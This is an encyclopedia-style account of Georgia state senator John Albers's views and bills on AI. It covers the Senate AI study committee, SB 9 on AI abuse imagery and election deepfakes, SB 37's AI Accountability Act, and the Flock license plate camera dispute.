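# John Albers's public views on state AI regulation, innovation and federal preemption

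## The Senate study committee on AI and Albers's case for guardrails, 2023–2024

John Albers, a Republican state senator from Roswell, Georgia, north of Atlanta, has led much of the Georgia Senate's work on artificial intelligence. He took office on January 10, 2011 and chairs the Senate's Public Safety Committee. He has also worked in technology. Ballotpedia's *John Albers* lists a period as chief information officer of the law firm Fisher Phillips, a partnership at a financial services firm and service as a volunteer firefighter. BallotReady's *John Albers* gives his current job as managing partner of Sentry IT. He won another two-year term on November 3, 2026 with about 54 percent of the vote, down from the 61 percent that Ballotpedia's *Georgia State Senate District 56* records for 2024.

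In 2023 and 2024 Albers told hearings and interviewers that AI would do more good than harm, that Georgia needed legal limits on it, and that those limits must not hold back innovation. He usually calls these limits "guardrails" but does not define the term precisely, so readers have to infer its meaning from the reports and bills he has put his name to.

A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, either because the two conflict or because Congress reserves a field for itself. A study committee is a temporary panel of the Georgia legislature that hears testimony between sessions and recommends laws but cannot pass them. The legislature works on a two-year cycle. A bill that stalls in the first year carries over to the second, and whatever has not passed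 by the end of the second year dies. A House bill against deepfakes in political advertising died in the Senate in 2024, the second year of a cycle, so any successor had to start again in 2025.

### Hearings and interviews

On November 1, 2023, Albers's Public Safety Committee and the Senate's Science and Technology Committee held their first hearing on what AI would mean for public policy. "We do not want to stifle innovation here," Albers said in *State Senate Kicks Off Deep Dive into Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2023). "But we want to establish guardrails to protect Georgians." He didn't specify the guardrails, but witnesses suggested some. Fred Diodati of the consulting firm CGI wanted people to be able to trace how an AI system reaches a decision. Peter Stockburger of the law firm Dentons thought government frameworks for safe, secure, transparent and fair systems would work in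 the short run. Once AI became smarter than humans, he said, the standards would have to be machine-readable and built into the systems.

Albers wanted Georgia to have a governance framework within six months, but six months later the Senate was still choosing members for a committee to study the question. On May 28, 2024, the Georgia Senate (2024) announced that Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones had made Albers chair of the new study committee on AI. Albers now spoke of preparing legislation for the 2025 session.

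The Georgia Senate's SR 476, *A Resolution Creating the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, provided for six senators and three outside members: a university instructor, an attorney and a business professional, each with expertise in AI or AI law. The committee was to study the state's own use of AI, job displacement, and harms such as discrimination and privacy breaches.

At the committee's first meeting, on June 26, 2024, Albers said that AI "will literally cure cancer" but also "has the propensity to do great harm", according to Capitol Beat, a Georgia news service. Max Burns, a Republican, wanted the committee to foster innovation and put less weight on restrictions like those in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some uses and grades the rest by risk. Jason Esteves, a Democrat, answered that government's primary function is to protect its citizens. Albers's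 call for both innovation and guardrails was compatible with both positions, which was useful to him as chairman, but it left open which goal should take priority when the two conflicted.

Albers was clearer on education. At Georgia Tech on July 17, he compared AI in the classroom to the calculator, which he didn't have in elementary school, and argued that educators should teach students to use AI constructively. WNEG's *Georgia College Educators To Senate Committee* reports that the university witnesses broadly agreed. Ed Setzler, a Republican on the committee, worried that children would stop learning fundamentals such as math. The final report notes his concern and adds that schools that ban AI outright are failing to prepare students for work.

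Albers gave the fullest account of his thinking that same month in an interview with the Athens radio station WUGA, *Georgia Senator John Albers sees opportunities and risks in AI*. He traced his interest to his background in technology and to the moment, a couple of years earlier, when machines "could start to learn and teach". He said that because the state government charters Georgia's school systems, counties and cities, it had to work out how they should all prepare. He predicted that AI would bring cures for cancer and other diseases and raise farm output, but that people would also use it for harm. He named personal privacy and data as a concern.

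He went into most detail on jobs. He said innovations since the Industrial Revolution had mostly affected blue-collar workers, whereas AI would "actually eliminate a lot more white collar jobs". He described AI as "essentially replacing human workers over time in a number of fields", an unusually blunt forecast from a politician who was also promoting the technology. He advised worried Georgians to be nimble, keep their experience broad and learn the new tools, but did not suggest limits on employers. He also expected new jobs to appear, because if AI lets people live 10, 20 or 30 years longer, they will need others to care for them. Overall, he said, Georgians would see "more good than bad in AI" provided the state put "parameters" in place.

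Testimony to his committee later that year supported his remark that the state needed more blue-collar workers better than it supported his medical forecasts. On October 23 the Georgia Association of Manufacturers described a labor shortage in the plants: the number of unemployed manufacturing workers available for hire had fallen by more than 30 percent since January 2018, and one employer had raised wages by 22 percent and still could not fill its jobs. On November 8 the chief information officer of Emory Healthcare described software that writes up doctors' visits, a camera that warns staff when a patient may fall out of bed, and a conversational assistant for scheduling appointments. These uses are much more modest than the cure for cancer and decades of extra life that Albers forecast, and nothing in the committee's summary of the health testimony bears on either.

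Albers did not mention fraud or scams in his reported remarks at these hearings or in the interview. The resolution lists fraud first among the harms that called for new safeguards, but Albers's examples were privacy, jobs and elections. He told FOX 5 Atlanta's *Deepfakes and elections* that "the potential threats are enormous" from deepfakes in campaigns and that they "could literally sway elections". He was speaking after a January 2024 robocall imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary.

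In Augusta on September 12, Albers described the committee's task as finding how lawmakers could, "without stifling innovation, put those proper guard rails in place", according to Sightseers' Delight's *Georgia lawmakers exploring actions on artificial intelligence*. He also said, according to the same report, that one standard for all 50 states would be welcome but was unlikely soon. At the online meeting of October 2 he called AI "literally going to be the biggest thing that happens in our lifetime". Sightseers' Delight's *Expert* reports that Fred Miskawi, a CGI executive who sat on the committee and also testified to it, told that meeting that government should build guardrails and not roadblocks. Albers had been calling for guardrails for almost a year by then.

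### The business argument

Albers also ties AI to Georgia's standing as a place to do business. At the November 2023 hearing, he noted that the state ranked first for business and said, "We have to be number one in AI as well." In June 2024, he told the study committee that Georgia had celebrated first place for more than a decade and that "the only way we will stay the number one place for business" was to become the number one place for AI.

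Albers uses the remark to argue that the state should prepare, with experts to guide it. He made it in 2023 alongside his call for a governance framework, and in 2024 while opening a committee whose job was to recommend laws. Opponents of regulation often use a similar premise to argue that a state should leave AI companies alone, but Albers does not draw that conclusion.

Whether this premise supports guardrails depends on what makes a state first in AI. Guardrails would help if companies look for trained workers, clear law and public trust, but hurt if companies go where rules are lightest. Albers seems to assume the former, though he gave no evidence for it in these remarks. He did show an interest in getting people to use the technology. On October 23 he asked the state's agriculture commissioner, Tyler Harper, why more family farms were not adopting it. Harper said the reason was cost,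 and the committee went on to recommend grants for small farms.

The fullest version of the June quotation appears in *Georgia Legislature searches for (artificial) intelligence*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that wanted lighter rules than Albers might. Written after the committee's first meeting, the article judged the committee to be "in good hands" and credited Albers with a reputation for pragmatism. It said that some people wanted to regulate AI into oblivion, but that he did not appear to be one of them. It advised legislators to choose the least restrictive way of making AI safe, rely on existing laws and the courts, and fit any new rules to particular sectors rather than write a single framework. It preferred federal rules to state ones, but expected states to act because Congress would not. The praise gives some indication of how Albers came across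 to people wary of regulation, but it is not an assessment of the report he would sign six months later.

### The final report

The committee adopted its report on December 3, 2024, at the last of its eight meetings. The vote was unanimous, according to the Georgia Senate's *Sen. John Albers Announces Completion of Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Four Republican senators (Albers, Burns, Setzler and Shawn Still) and two Democrats (Esteves and Sheikh Rahman) served with Miskawi, Pascal Van Hentenryck of Georgia Tech and Robyn Crittenden of the consulting firm Deloitte. They met at the Capitol, a film studio, a cybersecurity center and a research farm, among other places.

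Business and public institutions supplied most of the witnesses. Amazon Web Services, IBM, Booz Allen Hamilton and Deloitte all testified, as did universities, state agencies and a hospital system. The lists of speakers in the Georgia Senate's *Final Report of the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence (SR 476)* (2024) include no labor union and no consumer group. Given that roster, several of the 22 recommendations are tougher on companies than one might expect. These are the ones that matter most for Albers's later bills and for the question of how far the committee wanted to go:

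| No. | Recommendation | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comprehensive AI plan and policy | Every state agency, school system, county and city |
| 2 | A comprehensive data privacy law, and a deepfake law covering election interference, transparency and labeling | Companies, campaigns and individuals |
| 4 | A state board for AI, and another year of the study committee | State government |
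| 14 | Disclosure of how products and services use AI | Companies whose AI systems operate in Georgia |
| 16 | Full disclosure whenever a person deals with an AI interface | Anyone who runs such an interface |
| 17 | Severe criminal penalties for deepfakes that confuse or spread disinformation | Users and developers |
| 18 | The same legal liability as for physical products | Makers and sellers of AI products |

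The first recommendation, by far the most detailed, sets out ten headings for a public body's policy, from ethics to incident response. It suggests naming an ethics board, auditing systems continuously and giving staff a way to override an AI decision. It makes no exception for size, although many of Georgia's 159 counties are small.

The liability recommendation is one short paragraph, but it could cost companies more than any other. American product liability law generally lets people injured by a defective product recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Whether software counts as a product is contested in many courts. The committee would have treated AI as a product and given people injured by it the same protections as people injured by other products.

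Most of the remaining items promote AI or prepare people for it. They include AI courses in schools, retraining for workers, incentives for film productions that use AI and the grants for small farms. Certification for transparent companies would be voluntary, and the committee only encouraged human oversight of AI in medicine, finance and public safety.

### Targeted or sweeping

Lawyers at Baker Donelson, writing in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), say that the committee chose "targeted interventions" over "sweeping prohibitions and regulations". Their account was published 17 months after the committee's report, and neither Albers nor the committee used this wording in presenting the recommendations. The description resembles advice the committee received at its September meeting from Renzo Soto of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. Soto urged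 lawmakers to avoid blanket prohibitions on AI and restrict only specific uses with a clearly demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm. He also opposed forced sharing of proprietary information and a registry of AI systems.

The lawyers are right about prohibitions. The report does not ban any general kind of AI system, require a license or propose testing before release. Its one outright ban, on deepfakes, is worded broadly. It says that advertising or influencing people through deepfakes "has no legitimate purpose", which on its face would cover an advertisement that used an actor's cloned voice under license. A bill would need narrower language, at least to survive a free speech challenge.

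The duties in recommendations 14, 16 and 18, however, apply to "any" AI system, interaction or product, whatever the risk. The committee's proposed definition of AI widens them further because it covers any machine-based system that receives information and emulates a human cognitive process such as predicting or communicating, which arguably includes a spam filter. These three recommendations therefore go beyond the demonstrated harms Soto had in mind and don't follow the sector-by-sector approach R Street preferred, although holding companies liable through the courts fits R Street's preference for existing remedies. The privacy recommendation is closer to the comprehensive law that Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, requested at the same September meeting, which would give people the right to see, correct and delete data about them. It also partly meets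 TechNet's request for privacy rules that work across state lines, since the committee asked for a law "similar to other states".

The committee recommended few bans but broad obligations, and left nearly all the hard drafting for later. It didn't say which agency would enforce the disclosure rules or how large the fines would be. So two senators who disagreed about restrictions in June could both vote for the recommendations in December.

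It is less certain how much of the report reflects Albers's own views. He chaired the committee, announced the report, and endorsed it as a whole in a statement on December 3, 2024. "We must balance innovation with safeguards to protect privacy, fairness, and transparency," he said, adding that he looked forward to turning the recommendations into policy. The statement lists liability standards for AI products among the report's highlights, but Albers does not mention liability in his quoted remarks. His own legislation better indicates what he was prepared to fight for. He took up the deepfake recommendation in Senate Bill 9, and the AI board and the plans for public bodies also reached the legislature as bills.

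## Senate Bill 9: AI-generated abuse material and election deepfakes

Albers filed Senate Bill 9 (SB 9) in January 2025 to punish people who distribute AI-generated sexual images of children or use AI to commit other crimes. Two months later the House replaced his text with a ban on election deepfakes. It drew the ban from a 2024 campaign against election deepfakes in which Albers had also taken part. The Senate rejected the replacement in January 2026, and neither text became law.

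### The 2024 election bills

Twelve senators filed Senate Bill 392 on January 24, 2024, three days after the fake Biden robocall, according to Atlanta Civic Circle's *Does Georgia's bill banning deepfakes go too far* (2024). Under the bill, anyone who created a deepfake to influence an election would have committed a felony. The prison term ranged from one year to five, and a court could add a fine as high as $50,000. Albers, who introduced it, told FOX 5 Atlanta that he didn't want "something that's false unduly impacting our elections".

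Sarah Hunt-Blackwell of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia testified on Albers's bill, SB 392, before the Senate Judiciary Committee on January 29. In *Prepared Remarks*, Hunt-Blackwell (2024) refers to the bill by number and thanks Albers for introducing it. *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*, from the Atlanta public radio station WABE, misidentifies the bill as House Bill 986, a similar measure by Representative Brad Thomas, a Republican. SB 392 never left the committee.

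Thomas's bill got further, passing the House 148–22 on February 22. LegiScan's *GA HB986* (2024) lists Albers as its Senate sponsor. *Bill criminalizing AI use in deceptive election ads* (Williams, 2024) describes how Thomas, in March, played the Judiciary Committee a clone of the voice of an absent senator who opposed the bill. The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate tabled it on March 26 and never returned to it. Thomas later told WABE that the legislature "wasn't quite ready for AI yet".

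Albers made the case again that August, while chairing the study committee. He told WABE that a deepfake used to sway an election "ought to be a concern to anyone" and said he did not see AI regulation as a partisan issue. Two of SB 392's sponsors were Democrats, which gave his claim some support on deepfakes. In December the study committee asked for a deepfake law that covered elections.

### The bill Albers filed

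Albers filed SB 9 on January 15, 2025, as the "Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act". That version did not ban election deepfakes. Its sponsors included Jason Esteves and Sheikh Rahman, the two Democratic senators from the study committee.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 9* made it a crime to knowingly distribute or solicit a computer-generated obscene image of a child, or to possess one with intent to distribute it. The image had to come from an AI system, look realistic to an average observer and appear to show a child under 16 in sexually explicit conduct, but the child did not have to exist. The image also had to be legally obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. The sentence was one to 15 years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the bill would punish anyone found in possession, but the new crime did not cover possession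 without intent to distribute.

The bill would have replaced Georgia's existing code section on distributing obscene material with the AI crime, so on its face it would also have removed the general offense. Later bills based on the same idea added a new section instead.

SB 9 also set heavier sentences for people who use AI to commit any of a long list of crimes. It identifies many of them only by their place in Georgia's criminal code. In plain terms they are:

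- stalking and aggravated stalking
- exploitation of a disabled adult, an elder person or a resident of a care facility
- enticing a child for indecent purposes
- publishing the identity of a rape victim
- theft, unlawful copying of recordings and residential mortgage fraud
- forgery and fraud, including internet and e-mail fraud
- offenses against public administration, such as bribery and perjury
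- offenses against public order and safety
- offenses against public health and morals, including obscenity and gambling
- fraudulent election interference

Fraud and elder abuse are therefore covered, but murder, assault and robbery are not. The election entry, which referred to a crime that Georgia had not yet created, was the closest Albers's own text came to the subject of SB 392.

A defendant who used AI in a listed misdemeanor would spend six to 12 months in confinement. For a felony, the minimum was two years and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors had to announce by the arraignment that they would seek the higher sentence, then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant had used AI knowingly and intentionally. "Use" meant causing an AI system to receive an input or provide an output, so one question to a chatbot could count if it formed part of the crime.

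Albers told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in early 2025 that the bill would clearly define AI in law and raise the penalties for crimes involving it. Neither his reported comments nor the bill explains why forging a letter with a chatbot deserves more punishment than forging it by hand. The best argument is probably that AI lets one person defraud thousands, but the minimum sentences would have applied equally to someone who used AI once, against one victim.

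The Senate Judiciary Committee made small fixes to the bill. It dropped the offense of identifying a rape victim from the list. It also added a year for felonies that already carried a minimum of two years or more; Albers's original wording would have left those penalties unchanged. The Senate passed this version on March 4, 2025.

### The House substitute

On March 11 the House moved SB 9 from a judiciary committee to its technology committee, which replaced the bill's text with a new one under the same number, called a substitute. The version that reached the House floor, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Committee on Rules substitute to SB 9*, dropped everything Albers had filed and revived much of Thomas's 2024 bill.

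It created a crime of fraudulent election interference that applied only to people working for or similarly affiliated with a candidate, party or political committee. The crime required publishing, broadcasting, streaming or uploading "materially deceptive media" within 90 days of an election. The term meant a recording or image that looked authentic to a reasonable observer but showed a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. A convincing fake made with ordinary editing software, without AI, would also count.

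Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew the material was false and intended to deceive at least one voter. They would also have to prove that the defendant aimed to significantly influence a candidate's chances, create confusion about how the election was being run, or influence a referendum. Asking someone else to commit the offense would also be a crime.

The substitute exempted activity that the First Amendment protects, including satire, parody, art and the work of bona fide news organizations. Broadcasters, streaming platforms and internet providers were not liable merely for selling advertising to a campaign.

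A campaign could still use AI-generated content if it disclosed this. The notice had to identify who had made and paid for the advertisement and who was being impersonated. It also had to state that AI was used and that the events might not have occurred. In a video, the notice had to fill at least 30 percent of the picture's height for at least 30 percent of the running time. Minor edits needed no notice.

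A first offense of election interference was a misdemeanor, and any later offense was a felony, with two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Breaking the disclosure rules carried a penalty of at least $10,000, and a campaign that broke them while raising funds had to give up the money it raised in the following ten days. The attorney general could prosecute only if the State Election Board recommended it first. The person depicted or a candidate harmed by the material could ask a court to stop it from spreading.

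The penalties and the range of people covered had both shrunk since Albers's first attempt:

| Text | Who could commit the crime | First offense |
|---|---|---|
| SB 392, January 2024 | Anyone | Felony, one to five years |
| HB 986, final text, 2024 | People tied to a campaign or political organization | Felony, at least two years |
| SB 9, House substitute, March 2025 | People tied to a campaign or political organization | Misdemeanor |

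The House passed the substitute 152–12 on March 27, 2025. Tong (2025) reported in *Georgia House advances bill targeting deceptive AI in political campaigns* that some of SB 9's cosponsors had not heard about the change. Emanuel Jones, a Democratic senator, said "No one has ever come to me" about election deepfakes. Thomas called the election measure a companion to the one on abuse material. The subjects are related, but SB 9 no longer contained both measures.

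### How SB 9 and its relatives died

The 2025 session ended before the Senate voted on the House's substitute for SB 9. Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026), the official record, shows that the Senate rejected the substitute on January 28, 2026, and lists no later action up to March 27. In June, after the two-year cycle had closed, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still listed the rejection as the last action. Each chamber had passed a version, but they never agreed on one. The bill is therefore dead, although PRIA's *Georgia SB 9* labels it "Passed".

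The Senate's record does not include a reason for the refusal. Albers may simply have wanted his own provisions restored, but the Senate had also let an election deepfake bill die in 2024.

The provisions Albers filed could still have become law through House Bill 171, which passed the House in February 2025. Tong's article calls that bill nearly identical to SB 9. This is true of the text Albers filed, but not of the election text the House had just approved. A 2025 Senate committee draft gave HB 171 the same short title as SB 9. The Senate sent HB 171 back to committee in January 2026, and LegiPlex's *Georgia 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* shows that it came out of committee again on March 27. It does not seem to have gone further, since AI Law Wiki's *Georgia Sends Two AI Bills to Governor* (2026) lists only a bill on chatbots and one on health insurance decisions.

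In March 2026 the House tried again to pass the two subjects together, adding the election text and most of Albers's original SB 9 to Senate Bill 594, a bill on impersonating people on social media. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Committee on Rules substitute to SB 594* reduced the election disclosure to a plain statement that AI was used. The House approved the substitute 159–6 on March 25, but the bill had died by early April. BillTrack50's *GA SB594* (2026) does not list Albers as a sponsor.

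### The free-speech dispute

The ACLU of Georgia supported the aim of the election bills but objected to how lawmakers wrote them. Hunt-Blackwell told WABE that HB 986 was "really vague". She asked whether someone would break the law by reposting a deepfake during the 90-day window if it was made before the window opened. Thomas said no, because the crime was uploading with intent to deceive. Hunt-Blackwell answered that the original uploader of a viral clip is often hard to identify.

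Albers called her criticism of his 2024 bill "inaccurate" but told FOX 5 Atlanta that he was fine-tuning it to reach a consensus. He had already compromised a little. At the January hearing, Hunt-Blackwell thanked him for a substitute that let people seek court orders and bring civil claims. She also asked for disclaimers and for exemptions for satire and the news media, and the House's 2025 text included both.

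The two sides disagreed more about criminal penalties. Hunt-Blackwell said felony charges for publishing online content would set an "unnerving and excessive precedent", and her organization, the ACLU, preferred court orders and civil suits. Thomas thought that deceiving voters in a major election "should carry a pretty heavy penalty". Making the first offense a misdemeanor reduced the disagreement, but the bill still included criminal penalties, which the ACLU opposed.

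Jenna Leventoff, a lawyer with the national ACLU, objected more broadly, telling WABE that if government decides what is true, it can use that power to stifle dissent. Thomas replied that "fraud is fraud". Her argument applies less to the House text than to a general law against disinformation, because whether a candidate said certain words is usually a question of fact. But officials would still have to decide what counts as parody, and a state board would decide which cases could go to prosecutors.

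Charlice Byrd, a Republican, criticized the bill much more harshly in the House debate. "This isn't freedom, it's Soviet-style control," she said, according to Route Fifty's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads*. She warned that the bill "could jail you," but voters with no tie to a campaign could not be jailed under it. Jasmine Clark, a Democrat, voted no because she thought the bill was too weak, since a well-funded campaign could spread deceptive material for most of the year and stop only when the 90 days began.

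Albers discussed the subject again in an early 2026 interview for WSB-TV's *Deepfake debate*. "We're not trying to take away people's free speech," he said, but "you need to make sure people understand that this is not true and accurate." He is arguing for labels more than for bans, which brings him close to Hunt-Blackwell, who had told WABE that her organization worries far less about adding information to a post than about removing it or prosecuting its creator. His position is also softer than SB 392, which originally proposed a felony.

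In November 2025 an account linked to Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, posted an AI-made video of Senator Jon Ossoff explaining a vote in words he never spoke. Critics found its small notice calling it a spoof barely legible on a phone, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns fake videos deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026). The House's criminal provision would not have applied because the election was more than 90 days away, and the campaign could have claimed the parody exemption. The disclosure rule would have been more useful because it required a notice many times larger.

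Of the 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, 28 required disclosure, according to a count cited in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Courts can limit disclosure laws too. In September 2026, a judge restricted enforcement of Montana's, as Ambarian (2026) reports in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*.

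### Punishing misuse

The abuse-material provisions were easier to defend constitutionally because they covered only obscene images. In 2026, the ACLU of Georgia dropped its opposition to another AI-image bill after lawmakers removed the parts covering non-obscene images. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws also excluded child safety from its proposal for Congress to override state rules.

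In SB 392 and SB 9 as filed, Albers turned "guardrails" into criminal law. The bills defined harmful acts and set punishments for the people who committed them. Neither bill required AI companies to test models, obtain licenses or add safeguards, and SB 9 tied its longer sentences to the defendant's use of AI. This approach was much narrower than that of the study committee's report, which also recommended holding AI makers liable.

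The approach protects innovation in that a company can build whatever it likes. Its weakness is that the state can punish someone only after they have made the image or sent the fake, and only if the police can find them. The Georgia General Assembly's 2025 *Senate Committee on Rules substitute to HB 171* went further than Albers had. Under that draft, the operator of a chatbot aimed at children could face up to 15 years in prison if the chatbot described obscene conduct to a child and the operator should have known that this was likely.

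## Rules for government's own use: Senate Bill 37 and license plate cameras

Twelve days after filing SB 9, Albers filed a bill on how governments use AI. Senate Bill 37 (SB 37), the "AI Accountability Act", would have required every public body in Georgia to publish its AI policies and created a state board to advise them. It never got a committee vote, and a House bill that briefly included parts of it also died. In 2026, police officers' misuse of license plate cameras prompted Albers to take a position on a technology that public bodies already used widely. He again wanted them to keep the tool and govern it better, but left much of the enforcement unspecified.

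### The AI Accountability Act

Georgia's *Senate Bill 37* applied to every state agency, county, city, school system and other political subdivision. It imposed no duties on companies, although a company that sold AI to a city might have had to answer the city's questions about it. The bill therefore left out the study committee's tougher recommendations, such as liability for the makers of AI products.

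Its definition of AI was as broad as the committee's, covering any "engineered or machine based system" that emulates a human cognitive process.

Each public body had until December 31, 2026 to put an AI usage plan on a public website, and had to maintain it after that. The plan had to cover at least:

- the body's goals for AI and the benefits it expected
- steps to avoid bias and treat different users fairly
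- data privacy, including how the body collects and stores data
- who is responsible for AI within the body
- compliance with relevant laws
- the role of human oversight
- employee training
- the response to malfunctions, bias and breaches
- how the body reports incidents to authorities and the people affected

The list does not include the names of the AI systems in use, so a city could arguably have published a complete plan without telling residents which products it had bought. The bill also made no exception for bodies that don't use AI.

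The Georgia Board for Artificial Intelligence would have had 12 members. The governor, the lieutenant governor (as president of the Senate) and the speaker of the House would each have appointed four, and the governor would have chosen the chair. The board would have published model usage plans and, starting by January 1, 2026, sent the state's leaders a yearly report with recommendations. It would have had no power to inspect a public body, reject its plan or order it to stop using a system.

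Members would have received no salary, only travel costs and an expense allowance of up to $105 a day. The bill refers to monthly meetings, so a year of one-day meetings would have cost about $15,000 in allowances if all 12 members were private citizens. The Georgia Technology Authority, a state agency, would have covered most other costs.

### The red-tape objection

The Senate Economic Development and Tourism Committee heard the bill on February 26, 2025. The Senate had recently passed the Red Tape Rollback Act, a priority of Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones. The Georgia Recorder reported that Frank Ginn, a Republican, asked why senators who were cutting bureaucracy should now create a board. Albers compared the board to the state's boards of public safety and corrections and said it would "help to guide all of us".

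Ginn said he was "still at a loss". He said the parole board decides who gets out of prison, and asked what an AI board would decide. Albers answered that it would make recommendations, not decisions, and would help public bodies use AI safely without stifling innovation. He repeated his usual argument that Georgia has to lead in AI to remain the top state for business.

That was a fair answer to the charge of red tape as far as the board was concerned, since most of the paperwork would have come from the usage plans. It was a weaker answer to the charge of duplication. Atlanta Civic Circle (2025) reported that the Georgia Technology Authority already had an AI office and an advisory council that had issued guidance for state bodies. Executive agencies also already needed the authority's approval before using an AI tool. The better argument for the board was that counties, cities and schools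 could have used its model plans.

Albers also told the committee that AI experts would fill the board, but the bill required only people "of recognized ability and achievement". In *Real Intelligence*, the Georgia political blog Peach Pundit praised the bill for relying on expertise rather than legislators' assumptions. It acknowledged that the appointments could become political but thought the risk was low because few people would covet the seats.

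Max Burns, a Republican cosponsor, gave the bill qualified support. He said he was "fundamentally opposed to boards, but we have to have something here to provide oversight". He cited HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, presumably as a joke.

The committee's chairman, Brandon Beach, said Congressman Rich McCormick had called to ask the state to leave AI to Congress. Beach also had doubts about creating a new board. The committee did not vote, and Beach promised another hearing, but BillTrack50 lists no further action. SB 37 missed the March 6 deadline for passing the Senate and died on April 2, 2026, at the end of the two-year cycle. A bill by Senate Democrats to create a state AI commission, filed in February 2026, died the same day.

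### House Bill 147

Representative Brad Thomas, who was behind the 2024 election deepfake bill, also filed House Bill 147 (HB 147). As filed, the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 147* required the Georgia Technology Authority to list every AI system that state agencies used, including its name, vendor and capabilities, whether it helped make decisions, and whether anyone had assessed its impact beforehand. It also required the authority to write policies to ensure that no system caused unlawful discrimination. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the House passed the bill 172–0 on February 20, 2025.

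After SB 37 missed its deadline, senators considered moving parts of it into HB 147. On March 12, Ed Setzler, who chaired the Senate's Science and Technology Committee, asked whether the state should only make local governments disclose their AI or also tell them how to use it. He described a Georgia city that used AI in its parking garages to call the police at the sound of gunshots or breaking glass. The product could also recognize faces, but the city chose not to use that feature. Albers and Thomas planned to write a new version together.

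The committee approved a substitute on March 21. "We need to do this," Albers told the committee, according to Capitol Beat (2025). The Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to HB 147* from that month used SB 37's definition of AI word for word and extended the inventory to local governments. It dropped the board, and the Georgia Technology Authority would instead write model policies that public bodies could adopt or ignore. It also dropped Thomas's requirement on discrimination.

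Todd Edwards, who lobbies for Georgia's county commissioners, asked whether it was practical to require a report from small counties that don't use AI. The committee gave local governments until the end of 2027, but extra time doesn't really answer his objection. Still, a county without AI could have sent in an empty inventory, which is less work than writing the plan SB 37 would have required.

The full Senate didn't vote on the substitute in 2025. In March 2026 the committee approved another one, which removed SB 37's definition and the duties on local governments. It also no longer required the authority to put the inventory on a public website:

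| Text | Who was covered | What they would disclose | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 37, January 2025 | State and local bodies | AI policies | The public |
| HB 147 as filed, January 2025 | State agencies | AI systems in use | Governor, lieutenant governor and legislators |
| HB 147, March 2025 substitute | State and local bodies | AI systems in use | The public |
| HB 147, March 2026 substitute | State agencies | AI systems that inform decisions | Governor, lieutenant governor and legislators |

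Todd Jones, a House sponsor of HB 147, said in early 2026 that he expected no trouble in the Senate, according to Grady Newsource's *Bill Prioritizes AI Transparency by State Agencies, Teachers Retirement System*. But the Senate never held a floor vote, and the bill died on April 2, 2026. BillTrack50's *GA HB147* lists Setzler as the only Senate sponsor, though Albers spoke for the 2025 version and probably helped write it.

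### The dispute over Flock cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes automated license plate readers. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and store their plate numbers and details such as make and color in a database that police can search. Georgia has nearly 10,000 of them, according to an estimate cited in *Georgia leaders agree Flock needs guardrails* (Bluestein, 2026).

In 2026 more police departments audited their officers' license plate camera searches, and some found officers looking up friends and relatives. Homan (2026) reported in *GOP lawmakers call for more oversight of license plate cameras* that police had arrested at least 14 people for misusing the systems that year by late August. WSB-TV's *Lawmakers and law enforcement teaming up to address Flock camera misuse* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had resigned or faced arrest, investigation or other discipline.

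Albers set out his position that month in an editorial, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*. He begins with the cameras' benefits, writing that they helped police catch the gunman in a 2023 shooting in Midtown Atlanta and helped find more than 10,000 missing people across the country in 2025. The missing-persons figure comes from Flock. He also recalls the unrest of 2020 and argues that such technology, if properly governed, strengthens "the thin blue line between order and chaos".

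Albers calls the officers' misuse "unacceptable" and points out that state law already prohibits it. Flock had just announced that it was cutting its default storage period from 30 days to seven and giving every customer a tool that flags unusual searches. It was also adding automatic lockouts and giving agencies more control over how they share data. Albers calls these changes "constructive and necessary" but says "Flock must do more". He asks for stronger technical and contractual safeguards but doesn't specify them.

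The editorial also describes a task force with the state's sheriffs' and police chiefs' associations. The task force was to improve training, access rules and audits immediately, and to prepare recommendations for the legislature's return in January 2027. At a press conference on August 25, Albers warned against a "knee-jerk" reaction and said he did not know whether a new law was necessary. By September he was drafting a proposal. He told Bluestein, "We're not going to throw the baby out with the bathwater."

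This position was mild by national standards. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, backed a bill to ban them.

Albers does not mention AI in the editorial, so it is only indirect evidence of his views on the subject. Critics do connect the cameras to AI, and the ACLU (2026) says that the data makes it possible to "apply AI to uncover their occupants' private patterns of life". SB 37 would arguably have covered the cameras, because Georgia law describes plate readers as cameras "combined with computer algorithms" (Counsel Stack's *Georgia § 35-1-22*, 2026) and reading a plate is something a human mind does. If so, local governments with plate readers would have had to publish their rules on data storage, human oversight and incidents by the end of 2026, shortly before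 the task force's recommendations were due.

### Critics of Flock's changes

The ACLU thought the shorter storage period might be a step forward but found most of the other changes inadequate. It recommends deleting data after 48 hours, but under Flock's plan an agency can still choose to keep data much longer. Flock also said every search would now need a stated reason, and the ACLU replied that officers had gotten past an earlier version of that check by typing "hehehe".

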